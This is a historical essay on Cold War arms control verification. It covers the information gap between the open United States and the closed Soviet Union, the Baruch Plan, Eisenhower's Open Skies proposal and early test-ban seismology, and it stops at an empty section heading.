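# Open and Closed Societies in Cold War Arms Control Verification, and the Lessons for US–China Compute Talks

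## What verification is, and why the two sides knew unequal amounts

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. In arms control, the agreement limits weapons, and the parties are usually governments that distrust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about verification through most of the Cold War, from the first proposals to control atomic energy in 1946 to the inspection treaties of its last years. Soviet officials could learn a great deal about American forces from what Americans printed and sold, while American officials could learn little about Soviet forces without spies, aircraft or inspectors. A possible agreement between the United States and China on compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems, now raises a similar question about verification.

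A verification arrangement has to reveal a violation while the other party still has time to respond. How much time that requires depends on the weapon. Ten hidden missiles matter far more between states that have agreed to keep none than between states that keep thousands. In 1976 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency tied the amount of verification an agreement needs to the risk that violations would pose, as Allan Krass (1985) reports in *The politics of verification*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Timely detection also deters violations, because a government that expects to be caught before it benefits from cheating has a reason not to start. Detection can be well short of certain and still deter if the gain is small and the response would hurt.

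Verification draws on three kinds of evidence. The first is public information, such as budgets, newspapers and company catalogues. The second is what a state gathers on its own, through espionage or through what diplomats call national technical means, which are the state's own remote instruments for checking compliance, such as satellites, radars and seismometers. The third depends on the inspected party's cooperation and, most importantly, includes on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors examine a place with the host's consent.

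A host that cooperates with inspectors gives them collateral information, which is militarily or commercially useful knowledge beyond whether the host is keeping the agreement. An inspector who counts bombers at an airfield also learns where the airfield is, how long its runway is and how many guards stand at the gate. As Krass points out, the data that one government office uses to confirm compliance can help another office aim missiles.

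A state that learns more from the first kind of evidence has less need of the second and third. In an open society, outsiders can learn most of what there is to know about military and industrial affairs from public sources, while in a closed society the government withholds this information. The difference is one of degree, but it was very large in the early 1950s.

### What a Soviet attaché could buy

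On 1 June 1954 two American internal-security committees, one of them under the FBI director J. Edgar Hoover, sent the National Security Council a report on the information Soviet-bloc officials were collecting in the United States without breaking any secrecy rule. The CIA's *List of Reports and Memos June Recommending Certain Restrictive Measures* (1954) contains the report and an appendix of examples. Most of the examples concern attachés, the military officers on an embassy's staff.

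In April 1954 a Soviet official bought 29 aerial photographs of Boston and five of Newport, Rhode Island. Others bought 15 of Minneapolis and St. Paul, aerial maps of Dallas, Tulsa and Fort Worth, a railway atlas of the whole country, and 16 maps of the area around Fort Bragg, a large army base in North Carolina. The naval attaché's office placed eight mail orders with the Library of Congress for 156 technical documents on subjects such as armour plate, explosives and supersonic wind tunnels, and paid $397.75 by personal cheque. A member of the military attaché's office wrote to 48 industrial firms, including makers of nuclear instruments, to ask for catalogues and brochures. Soviet officers filmed the Nike anti-aircraft missile at an open day at Bolling Air Force Base.

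Sellers turned down orders for aerial views of Philadelphia, and the attachés did not get the photograph they wanted of Carswell Air Force Base in Texas. An assistant air attaché used a false name to order aerial photographs of New York City priced at $700. But the deception mostly hid who was buying, and the goods themselves were on open sale.

Printed sources revealed even more. In 1951 the CIA paid a group at Yale University to find out what the Kremlin could learn about American forces from a library. Sherman Kent, then one of the agency's senior estimators, describes the project in *The Yale Report*. A historian recruited 15 colleagues from departments including classics, chemistry and English, and in about ten weeks they produced 627 pages. They located some 251 army units, listed the larger warships by name and fleet, set out aircraft production schedules, and correctly identified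 the Navy's first air unit able to deliver an atomic bomb, which the Navy classified as secret. Kent guessed that the study was about 90 per cent correct. President Truman, defending a new secrecy order at a press conference, raised this to 95 per cent and blamed newspapers and "slick magazines", but Kent explains that most of the material came from official and semi-official releases. Defence secretaries testified to Congress on the record and deleted little from the transcripts, the services advertised their weapons to win recruits and money, and contractors did the same in trade journals.

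### What an American attaché could see

The Soviet government began closing areas to foreign diplomats in 1941. The CIA's *Soviet Restrictions on Travel by Foreigners* (1966) put the closed share of the country at 41 per cent in 1941, 50 per cent in 1952 and 28 per cent after a relaxation in June 1953. Official shares understate how much territory was out of reach, since a closed city can block the roads and railways to the open country around it. The committees of 1954 estimated that American embassy staff could not reach about 80 per cent of the territory before the relaxation and about 34 per cent after it.

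Even open territory was hard to observe. Embassy staff had to announce each trip in advance, which gave the authorities time to claim that the hotels were full or to arrange for someone to follow the traveller. In 1960, when roughly three-quarters of the Soviet Union was technically open, Western embassies reviewed 18 months of their own travel. With perfect visibility on every trip, they would have seen less than 5 per cent of the country, and CIA analysts concluded that they had actually seen less than 1 per cent. In 1966, about 50 of the 187 Soviet cities with more than 100,000 people were still officially closed, and many others had not received a foreigner for years.

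A Soviet circular of February 1954 banned foreigners from photographing or sketching anything military, as well as seaports, railway junctions, bridges, factories, laboratories, power stations, and panoramic views of industrial cities. The American embassy welcomed the circular, because taking any picture had been risky until then. A Soviet officer in the United States, by contrast, could buy aerial photographs of Boston in a shop.

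Soviet publications could not make up for this either, because, as Krass observes, they contained almost nothing on military matters. Kent recalls that when American and British intelligence pooled what they had on Soviet biological and chemical weapons in 1948, they produced a sentence to the effect that they knew virtually nothing. Three years later, the Yale group filled 81 pages on the American programmes.

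### The attempt to even things up

Hoover's committees wanted to forbid Soviet-bloc officials to obtain the maps and photographs, to require them to identify themselves in letters, and to bar them from listed parts of the country. They considered such formal restrictions the simplest and most effective remedy. They granted that controls on publication would also help, but thought fully effective controls would require more censorship than was feasible in peacetime.

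The same file records why the State Department dissented. The department argued that Soviet intelligence would get the material anyway, through agents, sympathisers and the international mails. It also argued that Moscow might retaliate against American attachés, whose open collection of information was worth more than the committees acknowledged. Finally, it argued that hydrogen bombs had reduced the value of a detailed city map, since a bomber pilot now needed to find only the general area. This last argument is good for cities but weaker for air bases, because a pilot sent to destroy bombers on the ground still has to know that their airfield exists.

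Eisenhower's administration tried both routes. In November 1954 the Commerce Department opened an Office of Strategic Information to help businesses voluntarily keep unclassified technical data from potential enemies, as The New York Times reported in *Federal Curb Put on Technical Data* (1954). Many publishers took it for censorship, according to TIME's *The Press*, and within about two months the department had barred the export of publications with technical information on 53 categories of products. CIA director Allen Dulles raised the matter of company filings that anyone could read at the Securities and Exchange Commission. The office studied the filings and found no appreciable strategic danger, as Dulles acknowledged in *Letter to Mr. R. Karl Honaman from Allen W. Dulles* (1955).

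On 3 January 1955, the State Department closed more than a quarter of the United States to Soviet citizens. This affected about 400 officials and family members, according to *Russians Barred in Quarter of U.S. Land* (1955). A 1957 State Department map in the Library of Congress' *Restricting Soviet Travel in the U.S. During the Cold War* (2017) shows that the closures generally covered military installations, ports, coastlines and industrial centres. They were meant to press Moscow into opening more of its own territory, but at first they failed. The closed share of the Soviet Union rose slightly in 1957 and fell below its 1953 level only in 1959. In a 1955 report, the National Security Council complained that even friendly people abroad were accusing the United States of keeping its own "Iron Curtain".

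Officially, the two countries had now closed nearly equal shares of their land, a little over a quarter each. The gap in what they knew about each other barely changed, because it had never depended mainly on where attachés could drive. A Soviet officer barred from an American port, for example, could still order a chart of its harbour by post.

### American secrets

The United States did keep secrets. A former senior service official told Kent that almost nothing about the American military was properly secret, but he made large exceptions for communications systems, intelligence sources, troop movements, war plans and sensitive weapons research. When an assistant Soviet air attaché asked the California Institute of Technology for a bibliography of its jet-propulsion reports, he learned that the bibliography was classified.

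Openness made such secrets harder to keep. The number of American atomic bombs was among the most closely guarded facts of 1951. A Yale physicist with no weapons background used published sources to estimate it at between 600 and 2,400, with 1,500 most likely. His estimate was too high. Some twenty years later, an official with access to the true figure commented that the physicist could have avoided the error, but had overlooked two public documents: a Canadian royal commission's report on a Soviet spy ring, which gave the power levels of the American plutonium reactors, and the Atomic Energy Commission's own reports to Congress. Kent thought Soviet analysts had very likely noticed them.

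### Two uses of Soviet secrecy

Secrecy protected Soviet forces from a stronger air force. Krass argues that by 1955 the United States had all the weapons it needed to attack Soviet nuclear forces before they could be used. But it lacked a complete and accurate list of their locations, and American target planners had to guess the rest. Keeping airfields unmapped therefore made them safer, and any scheme that would map them, such as the mutual aerial photography that Eisenhower proposed that year, would have removed part of the Soviet defence. Hoover's committees likewise warned that aerial photographs of American cities would help Soviet planners choose bombing targets.

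Secrecy could also hide weakness. A rival who cannot count bombers or missiles has to allow for more than may exist, and a government with few of them benefits from that caution. The evidence for this motive is more indirect, because Soviet thinking has to be inferred from American thinking. Kent mentions an American cabinet officer who announced the secret US estimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles at an open meeting of foreign statesmen because he wanted Moscow to hear it. Washington evidently saw some value in letting the Soviet leaders know that their number was no longer secret.

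A government hiding targets can tolerate a count as long as nobody learns the locations, but one hiding weakness cannot tolerate even the count.

### One rule, unequal results

Suppose, using invented figures, that the United States and the Soviet Union each have 100 military installations. Soviet intelligence has already located 90 of the American ones from maps, hearings and journals, while American intelligence has located 30 of the Soviet ones. A treaty then requires both countries to declare every installation and admit the other side's inspectors to all of them. Each side learns whether the other is complying, but the Americans also learn 70 new locations, while the Soviets learn 10.

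Limiting the visits reduces the problem but does not remove it. If a neutral body kept the two lists sealed and drew 20 sites in each country by lot, the American inspectors could expect to see 14 places that were new to them (20 × 70/100) and the Soviet inspectors 2 (20 × 10/100). The difference in new locations would drop from 60 to 12, but the ratio would still be seven to one, and neither side would have checked the remaining 80 sites in the other's country.

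A Soviet negotiator can fairly call this rule unequal, because his country reveals 70 secret locations and learns only 10. If the American air force is the stronger one, those 70 locations are also targets. An American negotiator can answthat the Soviet Union learned its first 90 locations without giving up anything in return, and that the rule only brings both sides up to 100. He can add that his side needs the visits more because it has so little other evidence of compliance. Both accept the numbers, but they disagree about whether the bargain should count what a state already knew.

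American planners expected to gain more intelligence from inspection than the Soviets would, but they too wanted limits on inspectors. A 1951 State Department paper on a proposed census of armaments advised that inspectors should check numbers, types and sizes but avoid technical specifications and performance data. The paper acknowledged that this would reduce what the United States learned about Soviet forces, but said it would protect sensitive American information.

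### Two political systems

Krass adds a second asymmetry and considers it more important than the one in information. In Moscow, a few people near the top could decide among themselves whether a treaty was safe. In Washington, a treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and any faction that disliked it could fight it in public on the ground that the other side might cheat. American leaders therefore needed evidence that would persuade opponents as well as themselves. Krass also considers the effects of Soviet secrecy exaggerated, and cites the former CIA director William Colby, who said that three decades of intelligence work had penetrated it. That judgement is fair for 1985, when satellites were overhead, but not for the 1950s, when Western diplomats were seeing less than 1 per cent of the country.

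The two governments also disagreed about whether verification or disarmament should come first. American officials considered a promise to disarm empty until they knew how to check it, while Soviet officials regarded checking before any disarmament as espionage. Krass found that 20 of 22 American verification proposals in the negotiating record involved intrusive monitoring, compared with 6 of 9 Soviet ones, though he warns that both sides made some offers expecting the other to refuse. Colby himself doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would welcome Soviet colonels into its secret workshops.

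The Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin complained in the late 1950s that the Americans wanted to argue about whether to store a bearskin in the refrigerator or in mothballs while the bear was still alive in the woods. Krass gives the American reply that it is sensible to find out whether the skin will keep before going out to shoot the bear.

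## From the Baruch Plan to Open Skies, 1946–1957

The dispute over whether inspection or disarmament should come first began with the atomic bomb. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. Under his plan, no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention under which states would renounce atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and settle the details of control afterwards.

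Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet mines and laboratories to foreigners while the Americans still held bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to destroy their known bombs with no way to learn whether Soviet engineers were building bombs in a country that few foreigners could enter. Soviet officials faced less of that risk because the American atomic programme soon began reporting publicly to Congress. Neither government accepted the other's plan, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

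### Openness and its price

In June 1950 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had worked with the American bomb project during the war, wrote an open letter to the United Nations. He argued that nations could not trust one another while they hid their affairs, and that no system of atomic control would last without that trust. His highest goal was an open world, with free access to information about every country and free exchange of ideas across borders.

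Openness of this kind would have required the Americans to give up little that they had not given up already. Soviet leaders would have had to change how they governed while their forces were still the weaker. Bohr had a good case that an open world would be safer, but a closed state would still have had to survive the transition.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes and summarises a 1951 CIA report on disarmament proposals, which considered what inspections would reveal about the United States. The analysts expected more frequent and less restricted inspections to leave the Soviet Union fewer chances to hide weapons, but also to expose more American secrets. They compared the military advantage each side would gain from collateral information. They recommended limits on inspection to protect American secrets, although they saw no other way to be sure of Soviet compliance.

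The State Department's paper on an arms census gave similar advice in the same year. A Soviet inspector did not need to visit the United States to find an army base, and would learn most by visiting the few places, such as weapons laboratories, that catalogues and hearings did not describe.

### Watching for an attack

By 1955 officials on both sides doubted that inspectors could ever confirm the abolition of nuclear weapons. In January Lewis Strauss, chairman of the American Atomic Energy Commission, told colleagues that complete disarmament was technically impossible for this reason (State Department, *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington*, 1955). In July Eisenhower admitted to the Soviet leaders that his government knew of no sure way to verify abolition. Negotiators had already turned from controls on uranium and plutonium to cuts in armies and conventional arms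 because of the verification problem (Boulden, *Open Skies*, 1990).

It also made surprise attack a more attractive subject. A government can hide a few bombs in a warehouse, but to destroy an enemy's bombers before they can retaliate, it has to prepare many aircraft at many airfields, which is hard to conceal from someone who is already watching. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles believed that no state would start a nuclear war unless it was certain of escaping retaliation. By that reasoning, observation that prevented surprise might also remove the reason to attack, even if both sides kept all their weapons.

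### The Soviet offer of 10 May 1955

Soviet policy had begun to change before the United States settled on its own proposal. Clemens and Griffiths, in an MIT study of Soviet arms-control policy, date the change from September 1954. On 10 May 1955 the Soviet government accepted ceilings on armed forces that Western governments had proposed: between 1 and 1.5 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. It also agreed to prohibit nuclear weapons in stages and proposed international control posts at ports, airfields and important road and railway junctions.

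Inspectors at these posts would watch for the men and equipment that an army gathers before it attacks. Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Soviet Communist Party, later told Eisenhower that the posts were meant to reveal any forward movement of national forces. Eisenhower concluded that the Soviet leaders were preoccupied with land warfare. They had reason to be, since Germany had invaded their country fourteen years earlier. Fixed posts also suited a closed society, because the hosts always know where an inspector is, and an inspector at a railway junction sees what passes through it but learns nothing about an airfield 300 kilometres away.

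The Americans objected that bombers or missiles might strike before any troops moved. *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956), an article in the American *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, adds that Soviet negotiators never made clear whether the posts could move, or what instruments and communications they would have. Eisenhower thought the scheme would need too many inspectors. Even so, Boulden notes that the May offer moved considerably towards Western ideas about inspection. At the Geneva summit, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, welcomed it for bringing the two sides closer.

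### The Quantico panel

In early June 1955, about six weeks before the four-power summit at Geneva, Eisenhower's special assistant Nelson Rockefeller gathered experts at the Marine base at Quantico, Virginia, to suggest what the United States might propose at the summit. W. W. Rostow, an economic historian, chaired the panel. Boulden reconstructs the panel's reasoning, partly from Rostow's 1982 book on the subject.

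The panel believed that the United States led the Soviet Union in most kinds of military strength, but that its lead might shrink over the next five years. It therefore wanted a proposal that would test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. No agreement would be worth much without inspection, so the test would be whether Moscow accepted an intrusive form of it. If Moscow refused, the United States could begin a large programme of military spending to keep its lead.

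Max Millikan of MIT suggested mutual inspection from the air, an idea he had heard at an arms-control meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The panel liked it and recommended two agreements in its report of 10 June. Under the first, the two countries would inspect each other's military installations and weapons, without limiting any, to learn what a later control system would need. Under the second, aircraft of any nationality could fly over any country for peaceful purposes, after registration and inspection at agreed control points. The panel deliberately left disarmament out of the inspection agreement, and this omission later became the main Soviet complaint.

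Few officials took up the idea at once. In a staff memorandum of 23 June, *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*, Lieutenant Colonel P. J. Corso (1955) complained that unrealistic proposals cancelled out most of the good points in the panel's report. Dulles had doubts about the plan and also feared that the United States might propose something for the sake of the moment and regret it later.

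Rockefeller presented the idea to Eisenhower in July and then waited in Paris, close to Geneva, where he won over the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the deputy secretary of defence. Dulles was the last to agree; Boulden reports that he liked the proposal's "drama and substance" and saw no risk in it to the United States. When the advisers met at the president's villa on the evening of 20 July, nobody argued against making the offer, according to a participant's account in the State Department's *July 20, 1955* (1955). They mainly debated whether Eisenhower should present it alone or as part of a general statement on disarmament. They also agreed to keep the proposal from the rest of the American delegation and from the British and French, apart from a hint that such a statement might come.

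### The offer at Geneva

The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, chaired the session of 21 July and opened the discussion of disarmament. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference* records that he repeated the May offer and complained that the Western governments had not yet answered it. He also asked the four powers to promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons.

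Eisenhower did not answer the May offer. He said past proposals had often gone further than inspection could support, so work on inspection should come first. He then proposed to the Soviet delegation that the two countries exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments, "from beginning to end". Each would also let the other photograph its territory from the air as much as it liked and take the pictures home to study. He called the proposal only a beginning.

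The other leaders had their own proposals. Eden suggested joint inspection of the forces on both sides of the line between eastern and western Europe. The French premier, Edgar Faure, wanted states to publish their force levels and military programmes and let inspectors check them. Both still praised Eisenhower's offer, and Bulganin said the statements would no doubt help bring about a solution.

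Khrushchev rejected Open Skies within the hour. *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955), by Bohlen, the American ambassador to Moscow, describes the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the plan would do nothing for disarmament and would only let the two intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had. Eisenhower told Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet wartime commander, that he would once have paid many roubles for good aerial photographs of enemy positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower replied that in peacetime such knowledge would reassure both countries.

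Accounts of Khrushchev's tone differ. Bohlen wrote that Khrushchev was polite and said he believed Eisenhower was sincere. A week later, Eisenhower told his advisers that Khrushchev had called the plan impractical and mainly propaganda, and in his 1963 memoirs he recalled Khrushchev calling it a "bald espionage plot". Bohlen's note is the earliest of the three accounts and the best guide to the wording. In all three accounts, Khrushchev rejected the plan, and Bohlen's note confirms that he raised intelligence-gathering from the start.

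### What the Soviet Union would have had to hand over

At the end of August the United States gave an outline of the plan to the UN disarmament subcommittee, whose members were the two superpowers, Britain, France and Canada. The text Boulden quotes called for the identification, strength, command structure and disposition of all major land, sea and air forces, and a complete list of military plants and installations with their locations. The two governments would exchange similar information simultaneously, and inspectors would spot-check it immediately. Each country would use its own aircraft, with a representative of the host country on every flight. Ground observers would be stationed with the armed forces and at key points, an idea the Americans had taken from the Soviet proposal of May.

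The exchange would move from less to more sensitive information. If a host broke the routine, for example by cancelling a flight, turning observers away from an agreed post or leaving a large airfield off its list, the other side would have reason to suspect an attack while there was still time to respond.

American planners saw the list of installations as a baseline for spotting new airfields, but to Soviet generals it was also the target list that the American air force lacked. The exchange was unequal even though both sides would hand over their lists at the same time.

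### Photographing 8.5 million square miles

Aerial photographs would then have to show whether the declared list was accurate. In his 1958 lecture *The Role of Photogrammetry in an "Open Skies" Program*, George Whitmore, chief topographic engineer of the US Geological Survey, estimated what this would have required but left the politics to others.

In November 1957 an American jet flew from Los Angeles to New York and back in 6 hours and 42 minutes, photographing the ground all the way from about 47,000 feet. At that height, a standard mapping camera covers a strip 13.5 miles wide. An aircraft flying at 750 miles an hour and taking a picture every 24 seconds could cover about 65,000 square miles in a day, or about 50,000 after allowing for overlap between strips. Whitmore put the area of the Soviet Union at about 8.5 million square miles, so a complete survey would take 170 aircraft-days,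 or 17 days of good weather with ten aircraft.

Such a survey would be fast but coarse. At its scale of 1:94,000, one millimetre on the negative represents 94 metres on the ground. An interpreter could find railways, airfields and construction sites, but would need pictures at about 1:5,000 or 1:10,000 to judge the capacity of a refinery or study a missile site. Whitmore's figures imply roughly 160,000 pictures for the coarse survey. Covering the whole country at 1:10,000 with the same camera and overlap would take about 88 times as many (9.4 × 9.4), or more than 14 million. Whitmore therefore expected inspectors to use the general survey and reports from the ground to choose a limited number of places for close photography.

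Whitmore warned against expecting too much from aerial photography. Enlarging a photograph cannot reveal detail that the lens and film failed to record. Some enthusiasts claimed that one aircraft could photograph a strip 490 miles wide and reveal the capacity of the oil refineries in it. Whitmore said that an interpreter looking at the edge of such a strip could at best identify a grey spot on the horizon as probably Omsk rather than Tomsk. Underground and camouflaged installations were an unsolved problem, and nobody had settled how often to repeat the flights.

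A single aerial survey would have given the United States most of the benefit for targeting the Soviet Union within weeks, because a map of airfields stays useful for years. The protection against surprise attack that Eisenhower promised to both sides would have depended on continued flights, prompt interpretation and observers on the ground, since a picture of bombers on a runway may be out of date the next morning.

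### The Soviet objections

Bulganin responded publicly in early August, telling the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that aerial photography could not produce the expected results because both countries had vast territories in which one could conceal anything. He also objected that the plan left out forces and bases in other countries, a point he developed in a letter to Eisenhower on 19 September. In the letter, he accepted an exchange of military information in principle, but wanted all states to submit it to an international body.

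The complaint about bases had force because the United States kept bombers and troops on its allies' territory, where Soviet flights over the United States would not have seen them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Americans met the objection later in August by extending the plan to overseas bases. Under the outline Whitmore describes, however, the plan would extend to other countries only after the arrangement between the two superpowers was in operation, so the Soviet Union would have opened all its own territory before it could photograph the American bases closest to it.

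Bulganin's argument about concealment and Khrushchev's charge of espionage seem to conflict, but both can be true because photographs can be useful for spying on some objects and still miss others. A camera is good at finding a long runway, which cannot move, and much worse at proving that a forest hides no missiles. On that view, the Soviet Union would have exposed its air bases without fully assuring the Americans that it was hiding nothing else. Jules Moch, the French delegate to the UN subcommittee, similarly said in 1956 that photography would not detect properly camouflaged rocket-launching platforms.

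By the autumn and winter of 1955, Soviet spokesmen were saying openly that the flights would identify targets for the American air force. The American magazine conceded that the bargain was unequal, since anyone could hire a private aeroplane and photograph 99 per cent of the United States without much risk, while American coverage of the Soviet Union was patchy. It also suggested that the Soviets objected because photographs would have shown their labour camps, but gave no documentary evidence.

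Soviet diplomats objected most often that the plan contained no disarmament. Khrushchev told Eisenhower at the buffet that it would leave armaments as they were and even allow them to increase. In November Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov offered to consider aerial photography, but only in the final stage of an agreement to reduce armaments and prohibit atomic weapons. Since both governments had admitted that nobody could verify such a prohibition, that stage was unlikely ever to arrive. The two sides were back at the disagreement of 1946, except that the Americans now proposed inspection without a fixed schedule for disarmament afterwards.

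Eisenhower answered that inspection would ease tension and so make reductions possible. Canada was the first country to endorse the plan officially, and its representative, Paul Martin, told the UN Disarmament Commission that a partial answer was better than none. This is reasonable if both sides give up about the same amount in the partial step. But the Soviet government relied on secrecy for its security, so it would have had to give up more at the start and trust the Americans to negotiate about disarmament later.

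### What Washington wanted

Some of the best evidence that Eisenhower meant his offer is what he told the National Security Council privately on 28 July. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), he said the proposal was meant to end the possibility of a massive surprise attack. He wanted to keep pressing it, even if the United States had to accept some of the Soviet inspection ideas. He also said that at Geneva he had offered to accept the Soviet control posts if Khrushchev would accept the flights, and that Khrushchev had not replied.

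The offer carried some political risk at home. Senator William Knowland, a leading Republican, imagined hundreds of Soviet aircraft dropping nuclear bombs on the United States during supposedly peaceful flights. Dulles answered that the plan might need relatively few aircraft. Harold Stassen, the president's special assistant for disarmament, later commissioned eight task forces to design an inspection system, and General James Doolittle led the one on aerial inspection. The scale of this work suggests that the offer was more than a gesture, though officials could also have started it because the president's prestige was now at stake.

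Other evidence suggests that some of the planners would have been content with a Soviet refusal. The Quantico panel had designed a test in which rejection would justify more American arms. Dulles dropped his doubts when he came to see the plan as a dramatic offer without risk. At the July meeting he insisted that nobody should treat it as a propaganda stunt, but he also advised waiting at least a month before criticising the Soviets for not accepting it. He listed the fact that the Soviet Union was now on the defensive among the successes of Geneva.

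This does not prove that Eisenhower expected a refusal. According to his memoirs, he was briefly hopeful after Bulganin's first response, though he wrote them years later and had an interest in appearing sincere. It is safer to conclude that his advisers had found a proposal that would benefit the United States whether the Soviet Union accepted or refused.

Part of the plan's appeal was the intelligence it would yield. Defence Secretary Charles Wilson told the Council that the plan would reduce fear because states would know where potential enemy forces were. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington* (1957) records that in April 1957 Stassen listed the aims Dulles had set for a first agreement, which included a lower risk of surprise attack and "a beginning of the opening up of the Soviet Union". Stassen thought that a limited agreement could advance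 such aims without requiring an unacceptable sacrifice from the United States.

Open Skies would have required the United States to give up some secrecy, though not much. Stassen and Eisenhower made clear that the blueprints would not include nuclear weapon designs, and the August outline left the most sensitive data until last. But six months before the summit, the State Department had closed more than a quarter of the country to Soviet travellers, and Eisenhower was now offering to let Soviet aircraft photograph the whole country.

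The photographs taken under Open Skies would have helped protect against surprise attack, but they would also have given the United States an intelligence advantage. Khrushchev could therefore reject the plan as unequal even if he believed Eisenhower sincerely wanted only that protection. The United States would still have had a list of Soviet airfields if a crisis changed Eisenhower's intentions or another president took office.

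### The ceiling that Washington withdrew

American conduct on disarmament gave the Soviet complaint more weight. In 1952 the United States had proposed the ceiling of 1 to 1.5 million men for itself, the Soviet Union and China. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, American officials did so because they believed the Communist governments, then committed to huge land armies, would never agree, so the United States could support disarmament in public without having to disarm. The article cites no document for this motive, but a magazine devoted to American air power had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed its own government.

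When the Soviet government accepted the ceiling in May 1955, it created a serious problem for Washington. An army of that size could not have kept the American bases overseas, including those in NATO countries, near their existing strength, and the division of Germany remained unsettled. In the subcommittee session of August and September 1955, Stassen "placed a reservation" on all earlier American disarmament positions, in practice shelving them. For a time he would discuss almost nothing except Eisenhower's plan.

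American officials presented aerial inspection as the first step toward disarmament. Soviet delegates asked what would follow it, and Stassen could not say, because his own office, the State Department and the Pentagon had not agreed. The British and French were also uncomfortable, because they had spent years narrowing the gap with Moscow over force levels and disarmament was popular with their voters. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, saw the damage and urged in *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)* that Stassen be given authority to lift the reservation, particularly on conventional forces.

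The Soviet negotiators now put a condition on aerial inspection by refusing to negotiate on the warning system until the Americans settled on a force level. To get photographs of the Soviet Union, Washington would have to accept a ceiling that would thin out its bases abroad. This was a coherent way to exchange unequal military concessions for unequal information. The magazine considered the Soviet demand very high, and blamed American publicity for raising it by showing how badly Washington wanted the flights.

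In the spring of 1956 the United States offered a smaller cut of about 14 per cent, to 2.5 million men, and persuaded Britain and France to drop the lower ceiling from their joint plan. The Soviet delegation accused the West of retreating from its former positions. A Western delegate replied that Moscow had retreated too, since it no longer held to its May 1955 position that large-scale disarmament required political settlements first (United Nations, 1956). This was a fair point, but the delegate did not explain why the Americans had abandoned a ceiling they had proposed themselves.

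### From the UN vote to the London talks

On 16 December 1955 the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7, with no abstentions, for a resolution that gave priority to Eisenhower's plan. The Soviet bloc voted against. The resolution also called for all disarmament measures that were then feasible and adequately safeguarded, so Western governments and Moscow could each cite it against the other. Khrushchev attacked the plan in a speech before the end of the month. Meanwhile, the Americans put on an exhibition in New York to show how inspection would work.

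The Soviet position softened briefly in early 1956. Bulganin's February letter to Eisenhower no longer confined aerial inspection to the final stage of disarmament. Under a Soviet plan in March, states would consider using aerial photographs at a particular stage, once confidence had grown, but the plan did not define that stage.

The Americans proposed a less risky first step, a test area of 20,000 to 30,000 square miles in each country where both sides could practise aerial and ground inspection. It would contain a naval installation, an air force unit and an army combat unit, but no sensitive military installations. Inspections there would have revealed few targets, so the Soviets should have found the offer more acceptable if espionage had been their only concern. Gromyko objected that it still separated control from any practical disarmament. He may also have feared that a successful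 test would strengthen the case for opening the rest of the country.

That summer Gromyko said the "notorious" flights had nothing to do with disarmament or control, although the Soviets had called aerial photography a method of control in their March plan. The Western governments disagreed publicly, and the British and French delegates reaffirmed the 1.5-million ceiling as their final goal. Lodge then dropped the demand that inspection come first. He described inspection as an integral part of disarmament that could accompany or even follow some reductions, and hinted that a small sample of territory would be enough to begin with. Gromyko did not respond directly.

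On 30 April 1957 the Soviet government offered to open about a third of its territory to aerial inspection in return for Alaska and the United States west of the Mississippi. The two areas were almost equal, at 2.78 million and 2.73 million square miles, but the American area was about three-quarters of the United States and Alaska combined. Exchanging equal areas favoured the larger, more secretive country, much as Eisenhower's proposal for complete openness on both sides favoured the country that was already open.

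At the London talks in August 1957, the United States, Britain, France and Canada offered the Soviet government a choice of inspection areas, from a small experimental zone to the whole of the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet delegation rejected them all. By then, American U-2 aircraft had been photographing Soviet territory without permission for more than a year. Governments did not sign an Open Skies Treaty allowing such flights by consent until 1992.

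## The test-ban talks and the number of inspections, 1958–1963

At the London talks of 1957 the Soviet delegation rejected every Western plan for aerial inspection, but it unexpectedly offered to accept control posts on Soviet territory to monitor a halt in nuclear tests, and to agree to them before anyone signed a treaty. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) traces the technical side of the negotiations that followed. Public fear of fallout had made a test ban popular, especially after debris from an American hydrogen bomb killed a Japanese fisherman in 1954. Checking compliance with a ban also seemed easier than inspecting a whole military establishment, because inspectors would visit only places where instruments had recorded a disturbance.

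### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

A nuclear explosion in the air produces pressure waves, radio signals and radioactive debris that instruments can detect far outside the testing country. When the explosion is deep underground, the debris stays trapped there. The United States carried out the first fully contained underground test, called Rainier, in Nevada on 19 September 1957, with a force of 1.7 kilotons (1,700 tons of TNT). Other countries can detect such a test only by its seismic waves, and about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as Rainier's.

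In 1958 seismologists agreed on only one way to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations. A clear downward first movement at any station therefore rules out an explosion. But the first movement from a small event is often too weak to detect above the background vibration, so seismic records cannot show which kind of event it was. Inspectors then have to visit the site, look for fresh tunnels or mine shafts, and perhaps drill hundreds of feet for radioactive rock.

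### The Conference of Experts

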